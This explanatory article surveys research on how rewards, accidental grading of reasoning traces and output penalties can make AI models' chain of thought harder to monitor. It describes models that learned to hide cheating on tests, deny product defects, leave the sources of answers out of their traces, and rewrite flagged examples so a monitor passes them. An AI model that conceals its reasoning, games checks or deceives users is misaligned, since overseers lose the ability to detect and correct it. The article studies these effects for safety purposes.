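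| Relation between the rewards | Meaning | Example of a trace reward |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing high-scoring text makes the model do computation that improves its output | 1 if every calculation is right |
| Orthogonal | Some high-scoring text also describes the computation accurately | 1 if the trace is in capital letters |
| In conflict | No high-scoring text can describe the computation that the output needs | 1 if the trace doesn't mention the discount |

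The last row creates a conflict because the right price depends on the discount. Suppose the model writes four traces under this reward and GRPO computes their advantages:

| Trace | Output reward | Trace reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the discount openly, answers 32.40 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the discount, answers 36 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't mention the discount, answers 32.40 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
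| Applies the discount wrongly, answers 31.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

Training reinforces the trace that leaves out the step its answer depends on, but only if the model sometimes writes such a trace. If the group did not include the third trace, the trace that shows its calculation and the one that gives a wrong price of 36 would tie for the highest reward.

The DeepMind researchers tested their predictions on two tasks. In one, a model tracked a series of coin flips while a monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model had to put a backdoor into a program while the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. They trained models on different pairs of rewards, and also tried a version in which the model learned from feedback in its prompt.

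The results matched the classification. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were aligned or orthogonal. One conflicting reward, a length penalty in the coin task, led the model to use abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret with certainty. So a reward can make a trace less informative without penalizing any particular idea.

Models were also harder to train with conflicting rewards. The researchers attribute this to current models' strong tendency to reason openly, which would explain why some earlier experiments found no damage.

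The framework also predicts that aligned rewards make traces *easier* to monitor. But if traces start out transparent, as the framework assumes, they have little room to improve. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that aligned rewards did not make traces harder to monitor in two fairly simple tasks.

### Which kind of reward is a validity score?

The three cases below suggest that whether validity scores are safe depends on what the scorer penalizes and what the output reward favors. The DeepMind researchers associate aligned rewards with process supervision, in which a scorer rewards sound derivations and penalizes flawed steps, and that alone would suggest that validity scores are safe. The cases extend the framework's definitions to validity scores and are not results from its experiments.

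**Correct arithmetic** looks aligned. A model that writes "10% of 36 is 3.60" and "36 minus 3.60 is 32.40" has done most of the work of finding the price. But the alignment belongs to the pair of rewards, and a mistake in the output reward can break it. Suppose the answer key wrongly gives 31.40. No correct calculation leads there, so the model would earn the most by writing four correct steps and then giving an answer that doesn't follow from them. (A faulty output reward can make traces uninformative even without a trace reward, as Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.)

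**Penalizing every false start** is more likely to cause a conflict. On a hard problem, a model may need to try several approaches before one works. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of success, the model can recognize a failure, and it has time for three attempts. The output reward is 1 for a right answer, and the scorer subtracts a fixed penalty for each failed attempt in the trace.

| Strategy | No penalty | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 1 |
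|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.20 |
| Up to three attempts, all written down | 0.78 | 0.55 | −0.39 |
| Up to three attempts, only the last written down | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Once the penalty exceeds two thirds, the model does better by giving up after one attempt than by exploring openly. Under any penalty, it does best by exploring but leaving its failed attempts out of the trace. Whether it can do this depends on how much it can work out without writing it down, and that ability is growing. The resulting traces would look like textbook solutions, and a reader could no longer see which approaches the model had rejected or why.

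Some developers already soften the penalty, though mainly to help models solve more problems. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) keeps the process reward small on problems that the model finds hard, to allow "more trial and error", and increases it once the model can solve them reliably. If every attempt at a problem fails, only the outcome counts. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) instead scores the steps even when every attempt fails. It penalizes only the wrong steps and rewards the good steps before them, so the model can learn where to resume its search.

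This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because a failed approach still lowers the score if the scorer counts it as an error. A better solution is for the scorer to distinguish guesses from claims. "Perhaps the discount is 4.60; no, a tenth of 36 is 3.60" contains no invalid inference, and a scorer that accepts it doesn't reward the model for leaving it out. Scorers that credit repairs, like the one Gan and colleagues built, come close to this.

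**Penalizing an invalid justification** has the least predictable effect. Suppose a note in the pen question gives the price as 32.40, and the model copies it and writes the invalid trace to support it. A validity penalty makes that trace less likely. The model might then calculate the price, as the developer hopes, or it might keep copying the note and write four valid steps to support the copied price. Both responses earn full reward. An honest description of the copying would earn less, because "the note gives 32.40" isn't a derivation, so the rewards conflict when the model copies. The penalty also removes the errors in the original trace, which might have led someone to investigate.

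A wrong conclusion is easier to deal with if a formal checker supplies the score. No valid argument leads from the question to 31.40, so the model has to change its answer to earn the reward. On many questions outside mathematics, however, a model can keep its conclusion by adding a premise that makes the argument valid but no more credible, so a developer would have to score groundedness as well.

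Some indirect evidence supports this concern. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that models trained to favor certain conclusions wrote plausible justifications for them even when their instructions required the opposite, although the training had not rewarded the content of the justifications. A developer can't tell from validity scores alone which way a model has responded, but could alter steps in its traces before and after training, as in the faithfulness tests, and check whether the answers still depend on them.

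### Rewarding traces that predict the output

If some trace rewards make traces less informative, a developer could try rewarding information directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out what this can achieve. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A monitor usually wants to know about one property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Given the question, the information that the trace carries about the output has two parts:

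information about the output = information about the property + information about the rest of the output

If the total is zero, reading the trace can't improve on reading the question alone. A positive total doesn't guarantee that the trace will help, because all of the information may be about something the reader doesn't need to know. For example, a reader might learn from the trace that the model will reply to the pen customer in French, but not whether the price will be right. Raising the total therefore helps only if some of the extra information is useful, but it has the advantage that nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for.

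Anwar and colleagues first used this reward alongside others, to keep traces informative while a model trained against a monitor. In their October paper, Bakker and Anwar use it as a separate stage of training without a monitor, known answers or labels. The model writes a group of traces and outputs for each question, and each trace earns

reward = [log *p*(output given its own trace) − log(average *p*(output) over all the group's traces)] ÷ output length

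A trace scores well if it makes its own output much more likely than the other traces do. The table gives an example with invented probabilities, natural logarithms and an output length of 1.

| Trace | Output | Probability given its own trace | Average over all four traces | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid pen trace | 32.40 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| "Apply the shop's usual rules." | 32.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
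| Carries the 4.60 through | 31.40 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Overlooks the discount | 36 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.3 |

The reward is higher for informative reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is valid. The vague trace correctly gets the lowest reward, but the two traces with wrong answers get the highest, because their outputs are rarer in the group and the traces account for them almost completely.

Bakker and Anwar add two safeguards. They cap the highest rewards in each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative traces. They also limit how far the model may change the output it produces from a given trace. Without this limit, the model could raise its reward by developing a private code in which, say, "apply the usual rules" always means 32.40.

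### Three damaged models

Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models with damaged traces, including GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to write shorter traces. An AI judge rated the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. On a set of difficult science questions, shortening had lowered the combined score from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of this drop while preserving 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the drop in score.

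The size of this recovery is uncertain. A recovery of 56% implies a score of about 3.66 on the science questions, but an appendix reports 3.47 for the same setting, which is slightly below the score before the repair. The appendix figures are lower on the other question sets too, so they may come from a different scoring run.

The second model, with 7 billion parameters, had been trained on programming tasks against a monitor until most of its programs passed only the tests the model could see. The third, another version of GPT-OSS-120B, played a customer-support agent. It had been trained on invented documents that taught it to deny product defects, and on other documents that described a monitor reading its traces. The table compares both models before and after the new training. The last two rows cover only conversations about defective products.

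| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programs that pass only the visible tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programming | Programs that pass all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Programming | Cheating programs caught from the trace | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Programming | Other programs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer support | Denials of a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support | Denials caught from the trace | 39.5% | 93.1% |

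Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of the conversations to about 2%. Much of the gain came from better behavior. When the damaged programming model received traces from the repaired one, it solved 47.6% of the problems, almost as many as the repaired model. So the new traces contained reasoning that led to working programs, and the damaged model could already use it.

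Without the limit on changing outputs, the monitor caught more of the cheating in programming (54.5%), but it also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other programs, and only 20.7% of programs passed all the tests.

The evidence from undamaged models is mixed. The improvement in predicting unsafe responses held on all three safety benchmarks. On the science questions, the share of traces containing a passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error. The average trace on those questions grew from 71 sentences to 115.

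Bakker and Anwar damaged all three models on purpose, and they acknowledge that the method may not repair failures that arise naturally in stronger systems. They also leave open whether the gains would survive further training or renewed pressure from a monitor. They didn't measure validity. Accuracy held up in the repaired science and mathematics model, which is reassuring because the reward can favor wrong answers, but correct answers don't show that the steps were valid.

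### Rewarding disclosure

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, use a monitor and train models to disclose what influenced them. They give a model tasks with an added influence, such as a suggested answer, and define a target response that the influence favors. In one of their three methods, an AI model judges the trace and the answer separately, and the reward depends on both verdicts:

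| Answer | Trace credits the influence and commits to the target | Trace does not |
|---|---|---|
| Target response | +4 | −2 |
| Other response | −2 | 0 |

This removes the incentive to copy the note in the pen question and then write an unrelated derivation. But in some of the tasks, the influence is pressure to deceive, and the target is the deceptive answer. A model that gives in and admits it earns 4, while a model that answers honestly earns 0. If one trace in a group of four is openly deceptive and the others are honest, GRPO gives the deceptive trace an advantage of +1.73 and each honest trace −0.58. The training may therefore produce a model that is easier to monitor but more willing to deceive.

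Fu and colleagues also improve the measurement of disclosure. Some models would give the target response without the influence, so a monitor's detections may include cases in which the influence made no difference. Let *R* be the share of target responses that the influence must account for, and *T* the share of target responses in which the monitor detects the influence. The detection rate for responses that the influence really caused then lies between two bounds, which can't go below 0 or above 1:

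(*T* + *R* − 1) ÷ *R* ≤ true detection rate ≤ *T* ÷ *R*

Suppose a hint raises the share of 31.40 answers from 20% to 50%. *R* is then (0.50 − 0.20) ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. If the monitor detects the hint in 45% of these answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 75%. Reporting only a figure near the top of that range would be misleading.

The researchers tested three models, three training methods and three monitors. A score based on the upper bound rose in all 27 combinations, and a score based on the lower bound rose in 26. The gains ranged from almost nothing to about 30 points out of 100. Fu and colleagues caution that these gains don't establish that the traces became more faithful, and they didn't test models instructed to avoid detection.

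Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, change how training updates the model without changing the reward. During these updates, their methods weaken the direct route from the question to the answer, for example by preventing the answer's tokens from drawing on the question except through the trace. In tests on arithmetic with hints, code repair and mathematics, models with 1 to 12 billion parameters came to rely more on their traces and revealed more of their shortcuts. In principle, a developer could combine these methods with a validity reward to make it harder for a model to copy an answer from a note and write a valid derivation that it never used.

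## How judgments reach training without being meant to

A developer that decides not to reward traces can still accidentally train a model on judgments about them. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still not training on the model's trace (Anthropic, 2025). Four months later, the company disclosed that a technical error had given its reward code access to traces during the training of three newer models.

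Judgments can also reach the trace less directly. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point to rewards on the output, people who read the trace before rating the answer, and training tasks that developers change after reading traces. A model trained to imitate earlier models' traces can also pick up the judgments that shaped them. A validity score can affect training through any of these routes, even if the developer collected it only to measure the model.

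### When the grader can read the trace

A grader of final answers needs only the question and the answer, but if the developer's code passes it the full record of the attempt, it also reads the trace. Suppose an AI judge grades replies to the pen customer for accuracy and tone. Two replies quote 32.40 euros, but the trace for one of them contains the line "10% of 36 is 4.60". A judge that sees this may give that reply a lower grade. Training will then make such traces rarer, although the developer never asked the judge to grade the reasoning.

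Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the error the company disclosed in April affected about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. In some cases, the reward code that received the traces included preference models, which score a response by how much people are likely to prefer it. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

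*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, recounts earlier cases. When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4, its priorities about keeping graders away from the trace were unclear, and questions from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped reveal this. Anthropic later credited a review involving METR with supporting training changes meant to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. With Opus 4.6, a separate error exposed fewer than 0.01% of the samples, mostly near the end of training, where they may have had more influence on the finished model.

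Small errors like that are hard to find. A person who checked 100 random inputs to the reward code would almost certainly have found the 8% error, but would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller one.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes newer estimates from a report that the company published in August:

| Model | Episodes with an exposed trace |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
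| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% from April, perhaps because the August estimates count only exposed episodes that Anthropic used in training. Mowshowitz describes the estimates as lower bounds. Anthropic had previously believed that almost all the leaks were gone, and then found more.

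In April, Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its trace, so it was not using a private code on those problems. But on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long traces, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

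According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes that the exposure made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, as its SHADE-Arena results reflect, but sees no evidence that the model's reasoning traces became less faithful. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could have raised the success rate without any exposure. Anthropic would have to train a second copy without the error to separate the two causes.

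### Effects too small to see in the grader

In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect when graders had received reasoning traces, scanned its past training runs, and found that this had happened there too. Redwood's staff saw a draft of OpenAI's account and assessed it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts, including the trace).

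OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effects. Giving graders access to the trace made no easily measurable difference to the rewards. A monitorability score also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence, because a large effect was plausible beforehand and would have shown up. However, a much smaller effect might also do damage. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model mentions in its trace that it wants to gain power for itself, and that the grader lowers the reward in those cases and no others. The share of all trajectories that receive this penalty is

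1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (The review prints a figure ten times as large, which matches the 1% that it uses instead of 0.1% in a footnote.) Over the whole run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without giving it up. Nothing else in its traces would change, so the monitorability score would stay the same.

OpenAI's comparison of graders would probably miss such an effect. It found that graders who saw the trace agreed with graders who didn't about as often as two graders without the trace agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If those two disagree in 3% of cases, which Redwood Research thinks plausible, the penalty in this scenario would raise the disagreement rate to about 3.1%. With 10,000 comparisons, chance typically moves the measured rate by 0.17 percentage points, so an increase of 0.1 points would be undetectable.

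Fifteen trajectories in a million might be enough because training runs are large. Redwood Research suggests that the run for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens, and 0.0015% of that is 150 million tokens. The review also assumes that the effect of weak pressure is proportional to its strength and to the number of trajectories. Suppose the trace's influence on the reward is one ten-thousandth as large as the total variation in the reward. Then 100 million trajectories would change the traces about as much as 10,000 would if the reward depended on the trace alone.

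This proportionality follows from the basic update formula when each update is small. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it, but says the companies' training teams probably know much more. If it holds, the weak pressure in OpenAI's run could add up to more than the total pressure in almost all published experiments on how training damages monitorability.

The argument shows that damage is possible, but not that it is likely. The model would have to mention such goals, and OpenAI's staff or monitors might well have noticed if it did so in one trajectory in a thousand. OpenAI told Redwood Research that it considers the scenario unlikely, but could not share its reasons.

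OpenAI also ran separate experiments in which training put pressure on traces. All but one had more affected samples than any released model, yet the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the trace sounded, did not change substantially. In its review, Redwood Research finds this evidence compelling for those properties but asks for experiments on rare remarks about a model's goals, which might respond to pressure at a different speed.

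News of the accident would have raised concern about deploying the models, and the review says that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of that added concern overall. It estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the training taught the models to suppress such remarks. Even then, the traces would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The main loss would be early evidence that a model had bad goals. Later models that learn from its outputs might also inherit the problem.

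This verdict depends on trusting OpenAI, which treats the size of the run as a commercial secret. The company added answers to the reviewers' most important questions, but Redwood Research says the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected selective reporting.

The argument about scale also applies to Anthropic. New controls at the company are meant to bring exposure below 0.1% of episodes, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull. In a run of ten trillion tokens, 0.1% is still ten billion tokens.

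### How a reward on the output changes the trace

Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that spillover affects monitorability more than these small amounts of accidental grading. Spillover can happen even when the code works as intended. OpenAI found that penalizing the trace taught a model to hide its cheating, and then proposed training only against monitors that see the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2026) shows that this can still make the trace less informative, and identifies two causes.

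One is that a reward for the output reinforces everything the model wrote before it. A model writes its trace and then its output, so the log-probability of the response is the sum of two parts. If the reward is a task reward minus a penalty, the basic training update is

direction of change = average of (task reward − penalty) × [∇ log *p*(trace) + ∇ log *p*(output given the trace)]

The penalty depends only on the output, but it also multiplies the term for the trace.

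Suppose a shop wants tidy explanations for its customers, so a scorer subtracts 1 if the *output* mentions a false start. The model answers the pen question four times and always reaches 32.40 euros, for a task reward of 1. GRPO's advantages apply to the trace as well as the output:

| Trace | Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false start | Tidy | 1 | +0.58 |
| No false start | Tidy | 1 | +0.58 |
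| Writes 4.60, then corrects it | Tidy | 1 | +0.58 |
| Writes 4.60, then corrects it | Mentions the 4.60 | 0 | −1.73 |

The average advantage is −0.58 for traces with a false start and +0.58 for those without one. Training therefore discourages visible corrections in the trace, although the scorer's input never included a trace. This happens because a model is more likely to mention a false start in its output if it has just written one in its trace.

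The other cause is generalization. The same parameters produce the trace and the output, so an update that makes "I first got 4.60" less likely in the output can also make it less likely in the trace. Korbak and colleagues had identified shared parameters as a possible source of pressure, and Drori and colleagues tested this idea.

They propose a remedy for each cause. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the part of the update that concerns the trace:

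direction of change = average of [task reward × ∇ log *p*(trace) + (task reward − penalty) × ∇ log *p*(output given the trace)]

In the pen example, all four traces have the same task reward, so they would all have an advantage of zero. Only the output that mentions the 4.60 would become less likely, but the penalty would still change the parameters that also produce the trace. The remedy, which the researchers call "mind and face", is to have one model write the trace and another write the output. Used alone, it doesn't remove the first cause, because the model that writes the trace still receives the penalty.

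### Three tests of spillover

Drori and colleagues tried the remedies in three settings. In each, they penalized something in the output and then checked the trace for the same thing, but didn't use the result of that check in the reward. They averaged the results over ten runs.

In the first setting, Qwen3-8B solved a puzzle and submitted its answer to a checking script. The researchers had randomized the correct answer, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it from the script. They either penalized outputs that contained the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script, or used an AI judge to penalize any talk of reading the script's code.

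In the second setting, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty if the output contained the derivative in fully expanded form. In the third setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were again random, but a hint from a "professor" revealed them. An AI judge penalized outputs that mentioned the hint.

| Setting | Effect of the penalty on the trace | Effect of both remedies together |
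|---|---|---|
| Checking script | Fewer mentions of reading the answer | Spillover disappeared and the reward stayed high |
| Derivative | The expanded form vanished | Most of it returned with the same reward |
| Hint | Far fewer mentions of the hint | Mentions returned but the reward fell almost to zero |

In the script and hint settings, the model kept using the source of its answer but mentioned it less often in its trace. This in effect conceals the source, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to do so.

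In the derivative setting, however, the prompt included worked examples that used the product rule, which doesn't require the expanded form. If the model switched to that method, its trace accurately showed a new way of solving the problem. The researchers have acknowledged that this result shows a change in reasoning rather than hidden reasoning.

Drori and colleagues write in their abstract that the remedies improve the combination of monitorability and task performance. This holds for the script and the derivative but not for the hint. Using only one remedy kept the hint visible in the trace but lowered the reward, so a developer can't assume that blocking spillover will leave performance intact.

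All three tasks are also fairly simple. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Luke Marks, Jacob Drori and colleagues, used toy environments too. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind commented that its model could exploit the reward with little or no reasoning, and objected that there was only one task. The later paper used more tasks, but copying an answer from a script or a hint still takes hardly any reasoning, so a model can easily leave the copying out of the trace.

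The results are therefore consistent with the evidence that models keep writing down the steps they need. Spillover is more likely to remove optional material, such as notes on where an answer came from or which approaches failed. Removing the failed approaches could even raise a trace's validity score.

Spillover may already have affected commercial models. In a Redwood Research post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses, without measurements, that Claude models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect put pressure on the trace. He doesn't think the accidents were the main cause. In his view, pressure on the output could easily carry over to the trace, because Claude models sometimes do their thinking in the output and don't distinguish sharply between the two.

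### People who read the trace before rating the answer

Many developers train a reward model on human ratings and then use it to grade new answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that if the raters can see traces, their opinion of the reasoning may influence how they rate the answer. The reward model then learns from those ratings, even if it never receives a trace.

The reward model can learn only from what appears in the answers. Suppose some replies to the pen customer say "32.40 euros" and others say "32.40 euros, and I double-checked the discount". The longer reply usually follows a trace in which the model wrote 4.60 and corrected it. Raters who dislike the messy trace give the longer reply a lower rating, and the reward model learns to score replies with "double-checked" lower. In later training, those replies get less reward, and so do the traces that lead to them. If every reply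 said only "32.40 euros", the reward model couldn't distinguish the ones that came from messy traces.

This route therefore passes on a weaker version of the raters' judgment. Korbak and colleagues present this effect as a possibility but don't measure it. Raters who see only the answer can't pass on an opinion of the trace, but they also can't penalize an answer for the invalid reasoning behind it.

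Showing traces to customers could create similar pressure. Korbak and colleagues note that it would let users report problems but could also push developers to make traces look safe, whether for legal reasons or to protect their reputation. They make no recommendation for or against it.

### Traces that earlier models wrote

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate examples, some of which come from earlier models. If they keep only examples whose traces pass a check, that check affects the new model much as a reward would. When a model trains on its own traces, keeping only those with a high enough validity score is equivalent to giving them a process reward of 1 and the others 0.

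The effect can build up over generations of models. Suppose 40% of a model's traces contain an openly corrected mistake, and a filter keeps 30% of these and 90% of the others. Corrected mistakes then appear in 18% of the training examples. If each new model reproduces the proportions in its examples and the developer applies the same filter every time, the share falls to 7% in the next generation and 2% in the one after that. This can happen without any of the models making fewer mistakes.

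Some of the imitation data for Mythos Preview came from previous models' transcripts, which Anthropic selected using filters that could read the traces. Apart from the technical error, this was the only exception Anthropic listed to its rule against training on monitors that read traces.

A judgment can also affect later models without any new filter. Anthropic says Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. This chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces. The company calls this the main indirect incentive of this kind that it knows of.

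OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the outputs of previous ones, according to Redwood Research. Redwood's review warns that effects on traces will be very hard to find in retrospect, so a company that fixes its reward code can still pass on the damage through its training data. Wang, Low and colleagues found that training on other models' data can increase control over the trace, which suggests that imitation could cause problems even if the older traces were sound.

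### Tasks that developers change after reading traces

Developers also read traces to find faults in their training tasks. If a trace shows that a model passed a programming test by altering the test, they can repair the task before the next training run. Korbak and colleagues warn that this may put evolutionary pressure on traces over several runs. What developers learn from the old traces determines which tasks the next model trains on, even though no grader reads the traces and the next model may start from new parameters.

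Suppose 100 tasks have loopholes. In 80 of them, the model writes in its trace that it is using the loophole, and the developers repair those tasks. In the other 20, it uses the loophole without mentioning it, so nobody notices. The next training run can reward cheating only on those 20 tasks. This is an improvement, but the traces may now be a worse guide to the cheating that remains.

Validity scores could also affect training through task selection. If developers remove every task on which traces score badly, they keep tasks that the model solves with valid reasoning, along with tasks on which the scorer can't detect the model's errors. The average score rises whether the remaining traces are valid or contain undetected errors.

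Anthropic tested its system for checking training episodes to see what it would miss. A key part of the system flagged about 90% of a set of realistic reward-hacking examples often enough for them to count as severe issues. It did not reliably catch some cases in which a model completed only the graded part of a task, and it missed a case in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. Repairs based on this monitor would leave such weaknesses in place.

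Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught. After a single attempt, the monitor still rated every example a severe issue. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and had up to ten rounds with five versions in each, about 40% fell below that level. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial because the company doesn't train against the monitor. Repairing tasks between runs gives a model far less feedback than the test did, so the pressure should be much weaker, but nobody knows how much accumulates over many generations.

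The effect of a change also depends on what the new tasks reward. After employees tried an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added tasks that penalize the model for gaining access it shouldn't have or for destroying things to get around an obstacle. These tasks give no reward for finishing the job, so a model would gain nothing in them by finding a less visible way to break the rules.

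## Keeping an evaluation separate from training

A developer who never acts on a validity score keeps it completely separate from training, but then has little reason to collect it. Most uses of a score affect some later model. If a developer uses a score to choose which version to release, cancel a release or repair a training task, the score affects which model people use or what the next one learns. Complete separation is therefore rare, but a developer can control how much information from the score reaches the model, and by which route.

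### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

Matt MacDermott argues that testing a finished model is very different from training the model to pass the test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post about which tests developers should train on, summarizes his example. A developer has a list of ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the aims its developers intended. A test gives the right verdict on 90% of aligned models and on 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains 1,000 models and tests each at the end, these are the expected results:

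| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned, so a developer who discards each failed model and tries another idea until a model passes will get an aligned model half the time, after training five or six models on average.

Now suppose the developer penalizes models during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to get around, so a small change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to make it pass. Training will probably produce that change before it makes the model aligned. Nearly all 1,000 models then pass, but only about 100 are aligned, so a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being aligned. Unlike the 50%, which follows from Bayes' rule, this figure depends on a guess about what training will produce.

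The same reasoning applies to a model that copies the price of the pens from a note and supports it with bad arithmetic. A developer can reject that model if it fails a validity test. Rewarding validity during training may only teach the model to write four correct steps while still copying the price.

How well rejection works depends on the quality of the ideas behind the candidates and of the test. If 1% of the candidates are aligned and aligned models pass twice as often as misaligned ones, a pass raises the odds that a candidate is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. Passing five such tests with unrelated errors would raise the chance to about 24%, but passing tests that miss the same problems would raise it much less.

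The example also treats the candidates as independent, but they share data, methods and staff, so a series of failures suggests that the whole list may be bad. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and if the first candidate passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if ten candidates fail and the eleventh passes, its chance of being aligned is only 19%. Anyone who relies on a passing result should therefore ask how many candidates failed before it.

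OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model did worse than its predecessor at being honest about which actions it had taken and at asking the user for permission before going ahead with tasks. OpenAI hoped to train further models from the same base model, and these will share any weakness that comes from the base. If OpenAI also trains them to pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a pass will mean less.

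### How much information a choice passes on

Information theory limits how much of a scorer's judgment can reach a model. Choosing one of *k* candidates passes on at most log₂(*k*) bits, so choosing among 16 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) passes on at most 4 bits. In reinforcement learning, each pass-or-fail reward can carry up to one bit, so a million rewards could carry up to a million bits.

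Training usually receives less information than this maximum. If 99% of responses pass, each verdict carries only about 0.08 bits on average because it is easy to predict. A million such verdicts still carry about 81,000 bits, roughly 20,000 times as much as the choice among 16 checkpoints.

If little information leaks from an evaluation, a bad scorer can do only limited damage. Suppose one training run in 10,000 produces a model whose invalid traces the scorer always rates as valid. Among 16 models from separate runs, the chance of at least one such model is at most 16 in 10,000, so picking the highest-scoring model can't carry a greater risk than that. In general, a choice that passes on *b* bits can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 2*ᵇ*. With a million bits, this limit offers no protection, and training can reach models that would practically never arise by chance.

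The information passed on by repeated choices adds up. A developer might pick the best of 16 checkpoints, continue training from it, and then pick the best of the next 16. After three rounds, the choices have passed on up to 12 bits. The limit on the risk in this example has then risen to 41%, and a fourth round removes it entirely.

The calculation also assumes that the training team learns only which candidate won. A researcher who reads the failed traces and rewrites the training tasks can pass on far more, since a page of notes can hold thousands of bits. But the number of bits doesn't determine whether passing them on does harm. A note that the answer key lists 31.40 instead of 32.40 will improve both the model's answers and its reasoning.

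### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing a model by its evaluation score inflates that score, even when the choice leaks very little information. Suppose 16 checkpoints are equally good, and each writes a valid trace for 80% of problems. The developer tests each one on its own random set of 200 problems. By chance, the scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. The highest of the 16 will be, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations above the true value, so the top scorer will appear to write valid traces for about 85% of problems, although it is no better than the others. The average excess grows to 2.5 standard deviations with 100 checkpoints and 3.2 with 1,000.

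Picking the winner can still be worthwhile if the candidates really differ. If their true quality varies as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. The developer then gets a better model with an inflated score. Testing the winner again on new problems gives an unbiased estimate, as long as the developer reports the second result whatever it turns out to be. (If all the checkpoints answer the same 200 problems, they share some of their luck, and the bias is usually smaller.)

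Testing the selected checkpoint on new problems corrects for luck in the scores used to select it, but the scorer still makes the same mistakes. If the checkpoint was selected because it writes errors the scorer misses, it will score well again. Only a different scorer or an expert can reveal those errors.

### A holdout that survives repeated use

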